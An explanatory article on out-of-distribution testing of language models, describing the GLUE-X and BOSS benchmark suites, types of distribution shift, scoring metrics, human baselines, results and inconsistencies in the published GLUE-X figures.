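# GLUE-X, BOSS and the Testing of Language Models on Shifted Data

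## What is an out-of-distribution test for a language model?

An out-of-distribution test measures how well a language model does a task on text from a different source than the examples it learned the task from. For instance, a model might learn to classify opinions in product reviews and then be tested on tweets. Two collections of such tests, GLUE-X and BOSS, came out in 2022 and 2023. GLUE-X extends an older benchmark called GLUE, and BOSS covers five tasks with twenty datasets. Researchers call them suites because each runs many tests under one set of rules. Most of the models first tested on them are now old, but BOSS still appears in surveys such as *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025).

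Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an out-of-distribution test in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, the paper that introduced BOSS. They took Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, classed them as negative, neutral or positive, and further trained a pretrained model called T5 on 10,000 reviews from each class. T5 then classified 90.94% of unseen Amazon reviews correctly, but only 49.90% of tweets with the same three classes, which came from a research competition, *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019). Random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time on the tweets.

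The unseen Amazon reviews are in-distribution (ID) data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. The tweets are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data for the same task that comes from another source or was made in a different way. One ID dataset and one OOD dataset make a shift pair, here "Amazon to SemEval".

T5 learned from the reviews by plain fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already picked up a great deal about language from unlabelled text, and fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples of one task. Given n texts x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights θ to make the average loss small:

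L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. Minimising this sum is also called vanilla fine-tuning or empirical risk minimisation. Every term comes from a training example, so any pattern that helps on those examples lowers the loss, whether or not it holds elsewhere. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a well-known case. When researchers pay people to write a sentence that contradicts another, the writers often add "not" or "never". A model fine-tuned on these sentences learns that negation means contradiction, and it fails on pairs where the second sentence contains "never" but follows from the first.

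In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user writes a prompt containing a few labeled examples, say three reviews, followed by a new text for the model to label. The same shift can still be tested by using reviews as the examples and a tweet as the new text, although if the model was pretrained on much of the web, its training data may have included similar tweets.

### What can change between two datasets

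In statistical terms a labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is the text and Y the label. The distribution gives the probability of each text turning up with each label. In an ID test the training and test data share one P(X,Y), and in an OOD test they do not. That definition lets in too much. As a footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* points out, reversing the labels of a two-class task also changes the distribution, and nobody would expect a model to cope with that. It helps to split the joint distribution into parts, which one can do in two ways:

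P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the text, and P(X|Y) the probability of a text given its label.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the wording might change from "This phone exceeded my expectations" in the training data to "luv this phone sooo much" in the test data.

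Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, toxic comments like "you idiot" might be worded the same way on two forums but make up half of all comments on one and 2% on the other. Suppose a certain swear word appears in 40% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones on both forums. A comment containing that word is toxic with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, on the first forum, but 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0196), or about 29%, on the second. The best guess therefore changes from toxic to harmless, even though the definition of toxic is the same. GLUE contains a real example in its WNLI dataset, where the training set is balanced but 65% of the test items carry the same label.

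P(Y|X) can also change because the same texts now get different labels, which most authors call concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Word use also varies by place, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a map of what Americans in different regions call a soft drink. The names of the shifts can confuse readers, because the 2022 paper uses "label shift" for this change in P(Y|X). The term more commonly means a change in P(Y), also known as prior probability shift, as in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

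A low score means different things under the two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the right answers follow the same rule as before, so a model that fails has not learned the rule. Under concept shift, a model can be marked wrong for giving exactly the answer its training data taught, and it is then unclear what good generalisation would be. If the input includes the domain ("mascara review: it doesn't run"), the ambiguity goes away and the problem becomes covariate shift again.

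Real shift pairs rarely fit one definition. Critics have long found covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, too narrow for common tasks, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that combines the two. The shift from Amazon reviews to SemEval tweets is probably a mixture too. Yuan and colleagues balanced the classes in both datasets, so label shift can explain little of the loss. Vocabulary and style differ, but the meaning of "neutral" may differ as well, since a three-star review tends to mix praise with complaint while a neutral tweet may hold no opinion. The score of 49.90 alone doesn't show how much each of these two causes contributed to the loss.

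### The tasks and their scores

Between them the two suites test seven main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Label the opinion in a text as positive or negative, sometimes also neutral | "The battery died in a week": negative |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" / "I have never seen a hummingbird": neutral |
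| Toxicity detection | Decide whether a comment is abusive | "Shut up, you moron": toxic |
| Named entity recognition (NER) | Find the names in a text and give the type of each | "Marie Curie moved to Paris": Marie Curie, person; Paris, location |
| Extractive question answering | Copy out the words of a passage that answer a question | "The shop opened in 1962 and moved in 1970." When did it open? "1962" |
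| Paraphrase | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | "How can I sleep better?" / "What helps you sleep well?": paraphrase |
| Linguistic acceptability | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical English | "Who did you see Mary and?": unacceptable |

BOSS includes the first five tasks. GLUE-X includes sentiment, inference, paraphrase and acceptability, and also has the model rate how similar two sentences are. The hummingbird pair is from a set of diagnostic items that Wang, Singh and colleagues wrote by hand for *GLUE* (2018). If the two sentences are swapped, the answer becomes entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still.

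Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It makes a model look better than it is when one class is much bigger than the other. In MRPC, a set of sentence pairs from the news, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "paraphrase" gets 68%.

F1 is calculated for one class from precision P, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall R, the share of the true cases it finds, with F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of questions from the website Quora, 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases, so a program that always answers "no" gets 63% accuracy but an F1 of zero. F1 is a weaker safeguard against such programs when "yes" is the common answer. On MRPC, a program that always answers "paraphrase" has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 81 out of 100. Named entity recognition calculates F1 over names, and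 question answering calculates it over words, so an answer with some of the right words gets partial credit.

The Matthews correlation uses all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gets 0 however uneven the classes are. GLUE uses it to score its acceptability task. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so a score of 38 means a modest but real ability to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, not an accuracy of 38%.

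### GLUE and its human baseline

GLUE was the standard test of language understanding when the first large pretrained models arrived. Wang and colleagues combined nine existing English datasets, kept some of the test labels private, and averaged the results into a single score, on which their best system got 70.0.

A year later, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated how much models could still improve on GLUE before matching people. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers with no special expertise, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and had five people label each of up to 500 test items. The majority answers earned a GLUE score of 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model in May 2019. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports that a model had reached 88.4 by early July. More than 20 single models later scored above the human baseline.

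There were good reasons to doubt that these models understood English better than people do. The human figure was low by design. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT, one of the leading models, scored 83.5. The models' lead was also uneven across tasks. On QQP the best model beat the crowdworkers by 13 points of F1, but it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. The model had presumably learned, in part, which pairs count as the same in this particular dataset, which is of little use on other data. On GLUE's diagnostic items, scored with a three-class version of the Matthews correlation, models reached 0.42 and people 0.80.

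A test set from the same source as the training data cannot expose this sort of learning, because both share the same patterns. The negation shortcut, for example, works as well on the test items as on the training items. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) write in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* that high accuracy "may be artificially inflated" for this reason.

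One response was to find harder tasks, which led to SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. Models soon reached high scores on it too, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticized its human baselines, partly because some of them rest on just 100 test items per task. The other response was to keep the tasks and change the data. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on GLUE's own training sets and tested them on datasets from elsewhere.

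### Why a suite, and how to read a drop

GLUE already had one small test across sources. Its largest inference dataset, MNLI, has a "matched" test section from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" section from other genres. BERT scored 86.7 on the matched section and 85.9 on the mismatched one. One pair of datasets isn't enough to judge how much a change of source matters, because the drop is small here but very large when a model is trained on Amazon and tested on SemEval.

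The choice of test set matters this much even when the model and its training data stay fixed. The T5 model that got 49.90 on tweets got 75.16 on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 47.38 on DynaSent, whose makers collected sentences that existing sentiment models would get wrong. Results from a single pair of datasets can't show whether a loss is due to the model, the task or the test set. A suite covers several tasks and test sets, so it can show whether a model or training method that performs well under one shift also performs well under others. Yang and colleagues criticized earlier work on these grounds, since most of it had covered one task or a few. Their own results support the argument, since ELECTRA-large had the best average but came first on only four of the eight tasks.

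The papers do not all report losses in the same way, however. ELECTRA-large averaged 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on GLUE-X. The absolute drop is a subtraction:

89.18 − 74.62 = 14.56 points

The relative drop divides that by the starting score:

14.56 / 89.18 = 16.33%

GLUE-X reports the relative drop. From Amazon to SemEval, the absolute drop is 41.04 points and the relative drop is 45.1%, so comparing the 41 from BOSS with the 16 from GLUE-X would mix an absolute drop with a relative one.

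Measuring the loss in points and measuring it as a percentage can rank models differently. In the GLUE-X results, RoBERTa-large falls from 87.83 to 71.62, a loss of 16.21 points or 18.46%. T5-small falls from 80.35 to 65.43, a loss of 14.92 points or 18.57%. T5-small is therefore more robust in points, but RoBERTa-large is slightly more robust in percentage terms.

Neither measure accounts for guessing. With three classes, random guessing scores about 33.3, so T5 beat chance by 57.6 points on Amazon reviews and by 16.6 on tweets. Its lead over chance therefore fell by 71%, compared with the 45% drop given by the plain ratio.

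## What does GLUE-X test, and what did it find?

GLUE-X keeps GLUE's training data and takes its test data from other sources. The models don't train on any text from those sources, labelled or unlabelled. Yang and colleagues kept eight of the nine tasks in Wang and colleagues' GLUE, leaving out WNLI because it has too little data.

| GLUE training set | What the model decides | OOD test sets (number of items) |
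|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this text from a film review positive or negative? | IMDb (50,000), Yelp (598,000), Amazon (4,000,000), Flipkart (205,041) |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | Grammar Test (304,277) |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these two sentences? | SICK (9,840) |
| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither? | MNLI mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) |
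| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | NewsQA, converted (119,525) |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) |
| QQP | Do these two Quora questions mean the same? | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) |

Yang and colleagues chose popular datasets from other domains that have the same label types as the corresponding GLUE task, and converted those whose format differed. For example, they rewrote NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, as question-sentence pairs to match QNLI. They also rounded SICK's decimal similarity ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4.

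This rule doesn't control how far a test set is from the training data or how hard it is, and the sets differ a great deal in both. Like SST-2, IMDb consists of film reviews, but longer ones. The mismatched section of MNLI was already part of GLUE, and BERT's score dropped by less than a point on it. HANS was built in 2019 to catch models that take shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence entails another because they share the same words. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that mostly counts shared words will answer that it does. A drop in score on HANS therefore reflects one known weakness more than a change of source.

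The Grammar Test is the only dataset that Yang and colleagues collected themselves. It comes from high-school English exams in which students choose the right words to fill a gap. A sentence counts as acceptable if it is completed with the correct option and unacceptable otherwise. One unacceptable item reads "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." An acceptable one states that a young man is the CEO of a company and continues "In other words, he is in charge of the company."

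These items are not much like CoLA's, which are mostly single sentences from linguistics books and articles. An exam option can also be wrong because it makes no sense in context. For example, "on the other hand" would make the sentence about the CEO odd but grammatical, and the sentence would presumably still count as unacceptable. The labels may therefore follow a somewhat different rule from the one a model learns from CoLA.

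### How GLUE-X scores models

When GLUE uses two metrics for a task, GLUE-X first averages them into one task score. It then averages the eight task scores, so each task makes up an eighth of the overall score whether it has one test set or four. The relative drop compares this average with the model's average on ordinary GLUE data.

The suite also gives each model a Friedman rank, which is its mean position across the tasks:

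rank_F = (1/n) Σ rankᵢ

Here n is the number of tasks and rankᵢ is the model's place on task i. ELECTRA-large came first on four tasks, second on one, third on two and fifth on one, so its rank is (4 × 1 + 2 + 2 × 3 + 5) / 8 = 17/8, or 2.13. T5-large's rank is 19/8, or 2.38. Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models, so a huge lead on a single task doesn't decide the order.

The ID scores come from GLUE's validation sets because some of its test sets have private labels. For each task, Yang and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the version of the model that did best on ID data. If they used the same validation items to choose the version and to report its score, the ID scores and the drops are both slightly too high.

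### The human baseline

To test how well people handle the same shift in data, Yang and colleagues hired annotators through a crowdsourcing company. Each had a degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. The annotators read basic instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each OOD dataset. Ten people labelled each SICK item, and two labelled each item in the other datasets. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.857.

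The annotators averaged 80.14 on the OOD data, against 87.10 for people on ID data. Yang and colleagues don't explain where the 87.10 comes from, but it is probably Nangia and Bowman's GLUE score of 87.1. Nangia and Bowman used non-experts and five labels per item, and their average included WNLI. If so, the 7-point human drop is only a rough estimate of the effect of new data, because the annotators and the list of tasks also changed.

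The OOD score of 80.14 doesn't have this problem and is directly comparable to the models' scores on the same datasets. But with a sample of 1,000 items and human accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way.

### What happened to the scores

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned nineteen models from nine families, all released between 2018 and 2020. Every model scored lower on GLUE-X than on GLUE. The relative drop averaged 20.05%, ranging from 16.33% for ELECTRA-large to 22.88% for the smallest GPT-2. ELECTRA-large also had the highest scores on both suites, 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on GLUE-X.

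| Task | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Loss in points | Best model, OOD | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.58 | 94.67 (ELECTRA-large) | 92.36 |
| STS-B | 88.06 | 81.14 | 6.92 | 81.14 (ELECTRA-large) | 80.28 |
| RTE | 88.45 | 78.74 | 9.71 | 81.52 (T5-large) | 86.53 |
| MNLI | 89.29 | 76.94 | 12.35 | 77.59 (XLNet-large) | 84.13 |
| QQP | 89.84 | 77.24 | 12.60 | 77.24 (ELECTRA-large) | 78.46 |
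| QNLI | 93.65 | 80.44 | 13.21 | 81.72 (T5-large) | 81.10 |
| MRPC | 92.60 | 69.96 | 22.64 | 72.66 (T5-large) | 79.31 |
| CoLA | 74.33 | 37.85 | 36.48 | 37.85 (ELECTRA-large) | 58.98 |

The losses vary so much that the average describes few of the tasks well. In sentiment analysis, ELECTRA-large lost under 3 points and still beat the annotators. But all four sentiment test sets consist of reviews, so they are fairly similar to the film reviews used for training. GLUE-X doesn't test a shift like the one in BOSS from Amazon reviews to tweets, where T5 lost 41 points.

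People beat the best model on five of the eight tasks, with large leads on CoLA, MRPC, MNLI and RTE. On QQP, QNLI and STS-B, people and the model score within 1.3 points of each other, and the samples are too small to show which is better. The models had also seen far more examples than the annotators, who had only a handful from which to work out how each dataset was labelled.

No model was best on every task, either on ordinary GLUE data (ID) or on shifted data (OOD). On both, ELECTRA-large came first on four tasks, T5-large on three and XLNet-large on one. The leader changed only on the two paraphrase tasks. ELECTRA-large led on MRPC with ID data and on QQP with OOD data, while T5-large led on QQP with ID data and on MRPC with OOD data. Yang and colleagues take the OOD results to mean that there is no "silver bullet" for OOD robustness, but the lack of an overall winner seems to come from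 having several tasks and to have little to do with the change of data.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the type of model matters more for robustness than its size. The T5 results support this, with relative drops of 16.98%, 18.47% and 18.57% for models of 738, 223 and 61 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The ELECTRA results don't support this conclusion, because the drop was 16.33% for the large version, 21.11% for the base version and 20.17% for the small version, a range of 4.8 percentage points. The range across the large versions of all seven families that have one is 4.6 points, so size made as much difference within ELECTRA as family did among large models.

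"Type" also includes how a model was pretrained. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was trained for longer and on more text, and RoBERTa-large's performance dropped by 18.46%, compared with 20.97% for BERT-large. This suggests that pretraining matters, which a table of architectures and sizes can't show.

Small models could do well on GLUE-X. ALBERT-base, which has under 12 million parameters, averaged 65.30, ahead of GPT2-medium, which is thirty times as large. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, averaged only 61.94.

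GLUE-X also examines how far apart the datasets are. In further experiments, ID scores mostly predicted OOD scores, though not on MRPC, and fine-tuning in two stages helped slightly.

### How much one task matters

CoLA has more influence on the GLUE-X average than any other task. ELECTRA-large lost 36.48 points on it, and since each task counts for an eighth, this contributes

36.48 / 8 = 4.56 points

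to the total loss of 14.56. Nearly a third of the loss of the best model therefore comes from one dataset of exam questions. The share is about the same for all nineteen models together, whose scores on the task fell from an average of 59.6 to 19.3.

Without CoLA, ELECTRA-large's average score would fall from 91.31 on in-distribution data to 79.88 on OOD data, a relative drop of 12.5% instead of 16.3%. Its lead over T5-large on OOD data would shrink from 1.81 points to 0.42. People would still outscore it, but by 3.3 points instead of 5.5, so about 40% of the human lead comes from the Grammar Test.

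Part of the reason is the metric. GLUE scores CoLA with the Matthews correlation, and most other tasks with accuracy or F1. Suppose a test has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and a model gets a share a of each kind right. Then TP and TN are both proportional to a, FP and FN are both proportional to 1 − a, and the formula reduces to

MCC = a² − (1 − a)² = 2a − 1

Under these conditions, every point of accuracy lost lowers the Matthews score by two points. ELECTRA-large's fall from 74.33 to 37.85 would correspond to an 18-point fall in accuracy, from about 87% to 69%. That would still be one of its largest losses, but smaller than its loss on MRPC. These accuracies are only an illustration, since the real datasets may not be balanced, but they show that the average combines scores on which a one-point drop means different things.

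The people who took the Grammar Test scored only 58.98 on the same scale, their lowest score by far, even though they had studied English or held a PhD from an English-speaking country. Either the items are hard or the exam's standard for a correct sentence differs slightly from what the instructions and CoLA examples conveyed. Either problem would also lower a model's score, even if the model generalised well.

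Averages have the same weakness in newer benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, which did not include GLUE-X. They grouped the questions in each benchmark by how similarly a model responds to them, and calculated how evenly the model's performance is spread over the groups. They then removed questions from overrepresented groups. This often changed average accuracy substantially where performance had been uneven, as on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, but hardly changed it where performance had been even. They recommend publishing a measure of evenness next to the average. GLUE-X's scores on each task partly show how even performance is, but the results for MNLI, RTE and the other tasks with several test sets are themselves averages, so a reader can't tell how much of the loss on RTE is due to HANS and how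 much to SciTail.

### Which words the models relied on

A model can give the right label for a bad reason, such as recognising the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews. To check for this, Yang and colleagues compared the words models relied on with the words people considered important. Two annotators marked the adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs that supported the label in 6,000 texts each from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

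For the models, Yang and colleagues deleted a phrase of up to three words and measured how much the model's score for the correct label fell, averaged over several texts x that contain the phrase p:

importance(p) = average of [score(x) − score(x without p)]

In "This movie was so unbelievably bad", deleting "movie" should have little effect on the model's output, while deleting "bad" should have a large one. Precision is the share of the words important to the model that people had also marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the model relied on.

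The overlap was small. ELECTRA-small had the highest F1, 20.54 out of 100, with precision of about 15 and recall of about 42. RoBERTa-large had the lowest, 11.45. The two human annotators agreed with each other far more, with an F1 between 84 and 87.

It is hard to draw conclusions about robustness from these overlap scores. RoBERTa-large classified 93.07% of the OOD reviews correctly despite its low overlap, while ELECTRA-small classified only 89.40% correctly. For inference, Yang and colleagues used e-SNLI, an existing dataset of human explanations, and RoBERTa-large had the second-highest overlap of all the models. The inference scores were between 31 and 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that they are higher than the review scores because the texts are shorter, which is plausible, since two selections of words from a short sentence are more likely to coincide by chance.

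The method may also lower the scores. As published, it picks out only phrases that begin with a negative word or prefix, such as "un-", while the annotators could mark praise too. If the experiment followed this description, that difference partly explains the low overlap.

### Errors in the published figures

Several figures in the paper are inconsistent with each other, both in the human baseline and in an appendix that compares the fine-tuned models with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which got one example per label in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Most of the main results are consistent. For example, the eight OOD scores of ELECTRA-large average 74.62, and the nineteen relative drops average 20.05%.

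| Figure | As printed | Recalculated from the paper's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| People's OOD average, GPT comparison | 80.14 | 81.31 |
| People's relative drop | 7.82% | 7.99% |
| People's lead over ELECTRA-large | 6.69% | 5.52 points, or 7.4% |
| ELECTRA-large's OOD average, text of the GPT comparison | 69.68 | 74.68 |
| GPT-3's drop | 11.51 | 11.51 points, or 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5's drop | 11.49 | 11.49 points, or 14.7% |

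The paper contains two sets of human scores, which differ on RTE, MRPC and QQP. One averages 80.14 and the other 81.31, but the paper labels both 80.14. The "6.69%" human lead equals 81.31 minus ELECTRA-large's 74.62, so it is a difference in points and is based on the wrong set. According to a footnote, the human scores for these three tasks were provisional and would change in the next version.

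The figure of 69.68 for ELECTRA-large appears to be left over from an earlier draft. Yang and colleagues use it to describe GPT-3.5, which averages 66.90, as only slightly behind, but GPT-3.5 trails ELECTRA-large's correct average by nearly 8 points. They also write that ALBERT-base beats BERT-large, although BERT-large scores higher in their results, 65.80 to 65.30.

The drops for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are in points, but they are listed in the same column as a relative drop for people. Converting them all to percentages keeps the order the same and widens the gap between people and the models. People lost about 8%, GPT-3.5 14.7%, GPT-3 15.0% and ELECTRA-large 16.3%. The claim that people cope better with the new data still holds after the corrections, subject to the doubts about where the 87.10 came from.

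The number of datasets varies by source. It is 15 in the published paper, 13 in the abstract on Microsoft's website, and 14 in the description of the code that Yang and colleagues released on GitHub. The list of test sets has 14 different names, or 15 if SICK is counted twice, since it supplies both similarity ratings and inference labels. The code attracted modest interest, with 93 stars (bookmarks by other users) and two forks (copies for further work) in a listing with data up to June 2025.

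## What does BOSS test, and how were its datasets chosen?

Each of the five tasks in BOSS has one ID dataset for training and three OOD datasets for testing, which makes fifteen shift pairs. GLUE-X mostly used popular datasets, but for BOSS, Yuan and colleagues wrote selection rules, gathered a longer list of candidates for each task, and ran experiments to decide which to keep. The scores below come from models they trained on each task's ID dataset by plain fine-tuning.

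| Task, ID dataset and ID score | OOD dataset | What it contains | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon, 90.94 | DynaSent | Sentences that sentiment models got wrong | 47.38 |
| | SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 |
| | SST | Sentences from film reviews | 75.16 |
| Toxicity: Civil Comments, 87.15 | AdvCivil | Online comments with edits meant to mislead a model | 57.47 |
| | Implicit Hate | Tweets from US extremist groups | 63.77 |
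| | ToxiGen | Machine-generated statements about minority groups | 68.83 |
| Inference: MNLI, 89.40 | ANLI | Hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model | 36.19 |
| | ContractNLI | Contracts, with statements to check against them | 37.06 |
| | WANLI | Sentence pairs that a language model wrote and people revised | 63.32 |
| Named entities: Few-NERD, 79.89 | CoNLL | Reuters news | 69.10 |
| | E-NER | Legal documents | 48.01 |
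| | WNUT | Posts from YouTube, Twitter, StackExchange and Reddit | 45.45 |
| Question answering: SQuAD, 93.14 | AdversarialQA | Questions that people wrote to fool a model | 51.19 |
| | NewsQA | Questions about CNN articles | 63.77 |
| | SearchQA | Quiz-show questions, with Google search results as the passage | 37.47 |

Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two. Yuan and colleagues used T5 for every task except named entity recognition, where it performed badly and they used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, instead. The models' size is uncertain because the paper's text describes the base versions, while captions above the same scores name the large ones.

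The toxicity scores also exist in two versions. In a later comparison with bigger models, the same fine-tuned T5 gets 88.63 on Civil Comments and 50.67, 62.29 and 65.74 on the three OOD sets. The two versions differ by nearly 7 points on AdvCivil, so small differences between methods on that dataset mean little.

### Where the test texts come from

Nine of the fifteen OOD datasets use text that people wrote for ordinary reasons, such as tweets, contracts and news articles, though some of it is still unusual. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes Implicit Hate, also known as Latent Hatred, as 22,056 tweets from the accounts of US extremist groups. Of these, 6,346 express hate indirectly, and each of those comes with a written statement of what it implies. A model that learned to recognise toxicity mainly from open insults would miss many of them.

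ContractNLI differs from MNLI, its ID set, in length as well as subject. Its test premises average about 1,709 words, compared with 19 in MNLI. T5, which was pretrained on passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores 37.06 on ContractNLI, only a little above chance. The length of the contracts may explain much of this low score, whatever T5 had learned about legal language or inference.

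DynaSent, ANLI and AdversarialQA were collected adversarially, meaning that their makers kept or wrote examples because an existing model got them wrong. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) describes the procedure for ANLI. Crowdworkers received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and kept writing hypotheses until a trained model gave the wrong label. They did this in three rounds with different passages, which came mainly from Wikipedia, though the third round added news, fiction and speech. The models used in these rounds had been trained on MNLI, among other datasets. BOSS also uses MNLI to train T5 on inference, so T5 probably makes many of the same mistakes.

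ToxiGen and WANLI are machine-generated. ToxiGen has about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), ToxiGen includes more subtle toxicity than earlier datasets, most of which were written by people. BOSS uses only 940 of the statements for testing, so a score near 69 has a margin of error of about 3 points.

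### AdvCivil

The remaining dataset, AdvCivil, is the only one that Yuan and colleagues made themselves. They wanted an adversarial test for each language understanding task and found none for toxicity. They started from Civil Comments, a large set of comments from news sites, and applied a perturbation attack that several of them had published in 2022. The attack adds typos and distracting sentences. As a made-up example, "You are an idiot" might become "You are an idoit. The buses run until ten." Three annotators then removed items that no longer fitted their label or no longer made sense. That left 823 items, averaging about 71 words, compared with 51 in Civil Comments.

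AdvCivil probably also has a much larger share of toxic comments than Civil Comments, judging by other models' scores. T0, which received only an instruction, scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 80.92 on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, which received worked examples in its prompt, scored 89.70 on Civil Comments and 20.17 on AdvCivil. These scores would make sense if about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic, and T0 labeled almost every comment toxic while LLaMA-7B labeled almost every comment harmless.

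If so, a program that always answers "harmless" would get about 90 on Civil Comments, which is more than T5's 87.15. Label shift could also account for much of T5's loss on AdvCivil. Suppose T5 correctly labelled 49% of toxic comments and 91% of harmless ones in both datasets. Its accuracy would then be

Civil Comments: 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 91 = 86.8

AdvCivil: 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 91 = 57.4

Both calculated scores are very close to the real ones, even though the calculation assumes that the typos and extra sentences had no effect. The true split is unknown. T5 seems to have been trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so it may well recognise more than half of the toxic ones, in which case the edits caused some of the fall from 87.15 to 57.47. Even so, that fall is a poor measure of how much typos lower a model's score.

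### The three criteria

The suite's code page, *ood nlp*, lists three principles: a model trained on the ID dataset should learn enough to handle the task, the datasets for a task should come from diverse distributions, and the shifts should be challenging. Yuan and colleagues applied them in that order.

For each task, BOSS first selects an in-distribution (ID) dataset that is large and varied. For toxicity it uses Civil Comments, which covers six kinds of toxicity and 24 target identities and is the only candidate with more than 10,000 examples of each class. For inference it rules out BioNLI and DocNLI because they have two labels instead of three, CB and ContractNLI because they are small, and ANLI and WANLI because they consist mainly of adversarial or difficult items. It chooses MNLI, which has ten genres of written and spoken English, over SNLI, whose premises are all image captions.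 For named entities it uses Few-NERD, by far the largest dataset, with 131,768 training sentences and 66 detailed entity types. For question answering it assumes that Wikipedia covers the widest range of knowledge and uses SQuAD, the largest of three datasets based on Wikipedia.

Yuan and colleagues next compared the remaining candidates with the ID dataset and with each other. They ruled out any candidate that came from the same source as the ID dataset or whose texts were very similar to it. Two OOD datasets should not share a source either, so only one of HSOL and Implicit Hate, which both consist of tweets, could stay. HSOL was less similar to Civil Comments, with a similarity score of 50.96 against 69.05 for Implicit Hate, but they preferred Implicit Hate because its toxicity is harder to recognise.

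Finally, they trained a model on the ID dataset, tested it on the remaining candidates, and kept the ones on which it scored lowest. They reasoned that an easy test set can't show whether robustness is improving. However, choosing hard datasets also makes the average performance loss larger than it would be on typical new data.

### The similarity score

To measure how alike two datasets are, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. For a dataset A with texts a₁ … aₙ, the first step is to average the embeddings:

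m(A) = (1/n) Σ e(aᵢ)

Here e(aᵢ) is the embedding of text aᵢ. The similarity score of datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their averages, times 100:

similarity(A, B) = 100 × m(A) · m(B) / (‖m(A)‖ ‖m(B)‖)

The dot stands for the dot product, and ‖m(A)‖ is the length of the vector m(A). A dataset gets 100 when compared with itself. Scores near zero mean that the averages have little in common. Scores can also be negative, as with the pair ContractNLI and SNLI, which gets −7.17.

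*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites BOSS for this way of measuring the distance between language datasets. The measure takes little compute and needs no labels, but averaging discards much of the information about individual texts. For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. In dataset A, half the texts are about football, with embedding (1, 0), and half are about cooking, with embedding (0, 1). In dataset B, every text is about snacks for football fans, with embedding (0.71, 0.71). The average of A is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the average of B, so the similarity score is 100, even though no text in A has a cosine above about 0.71 with any text in B.

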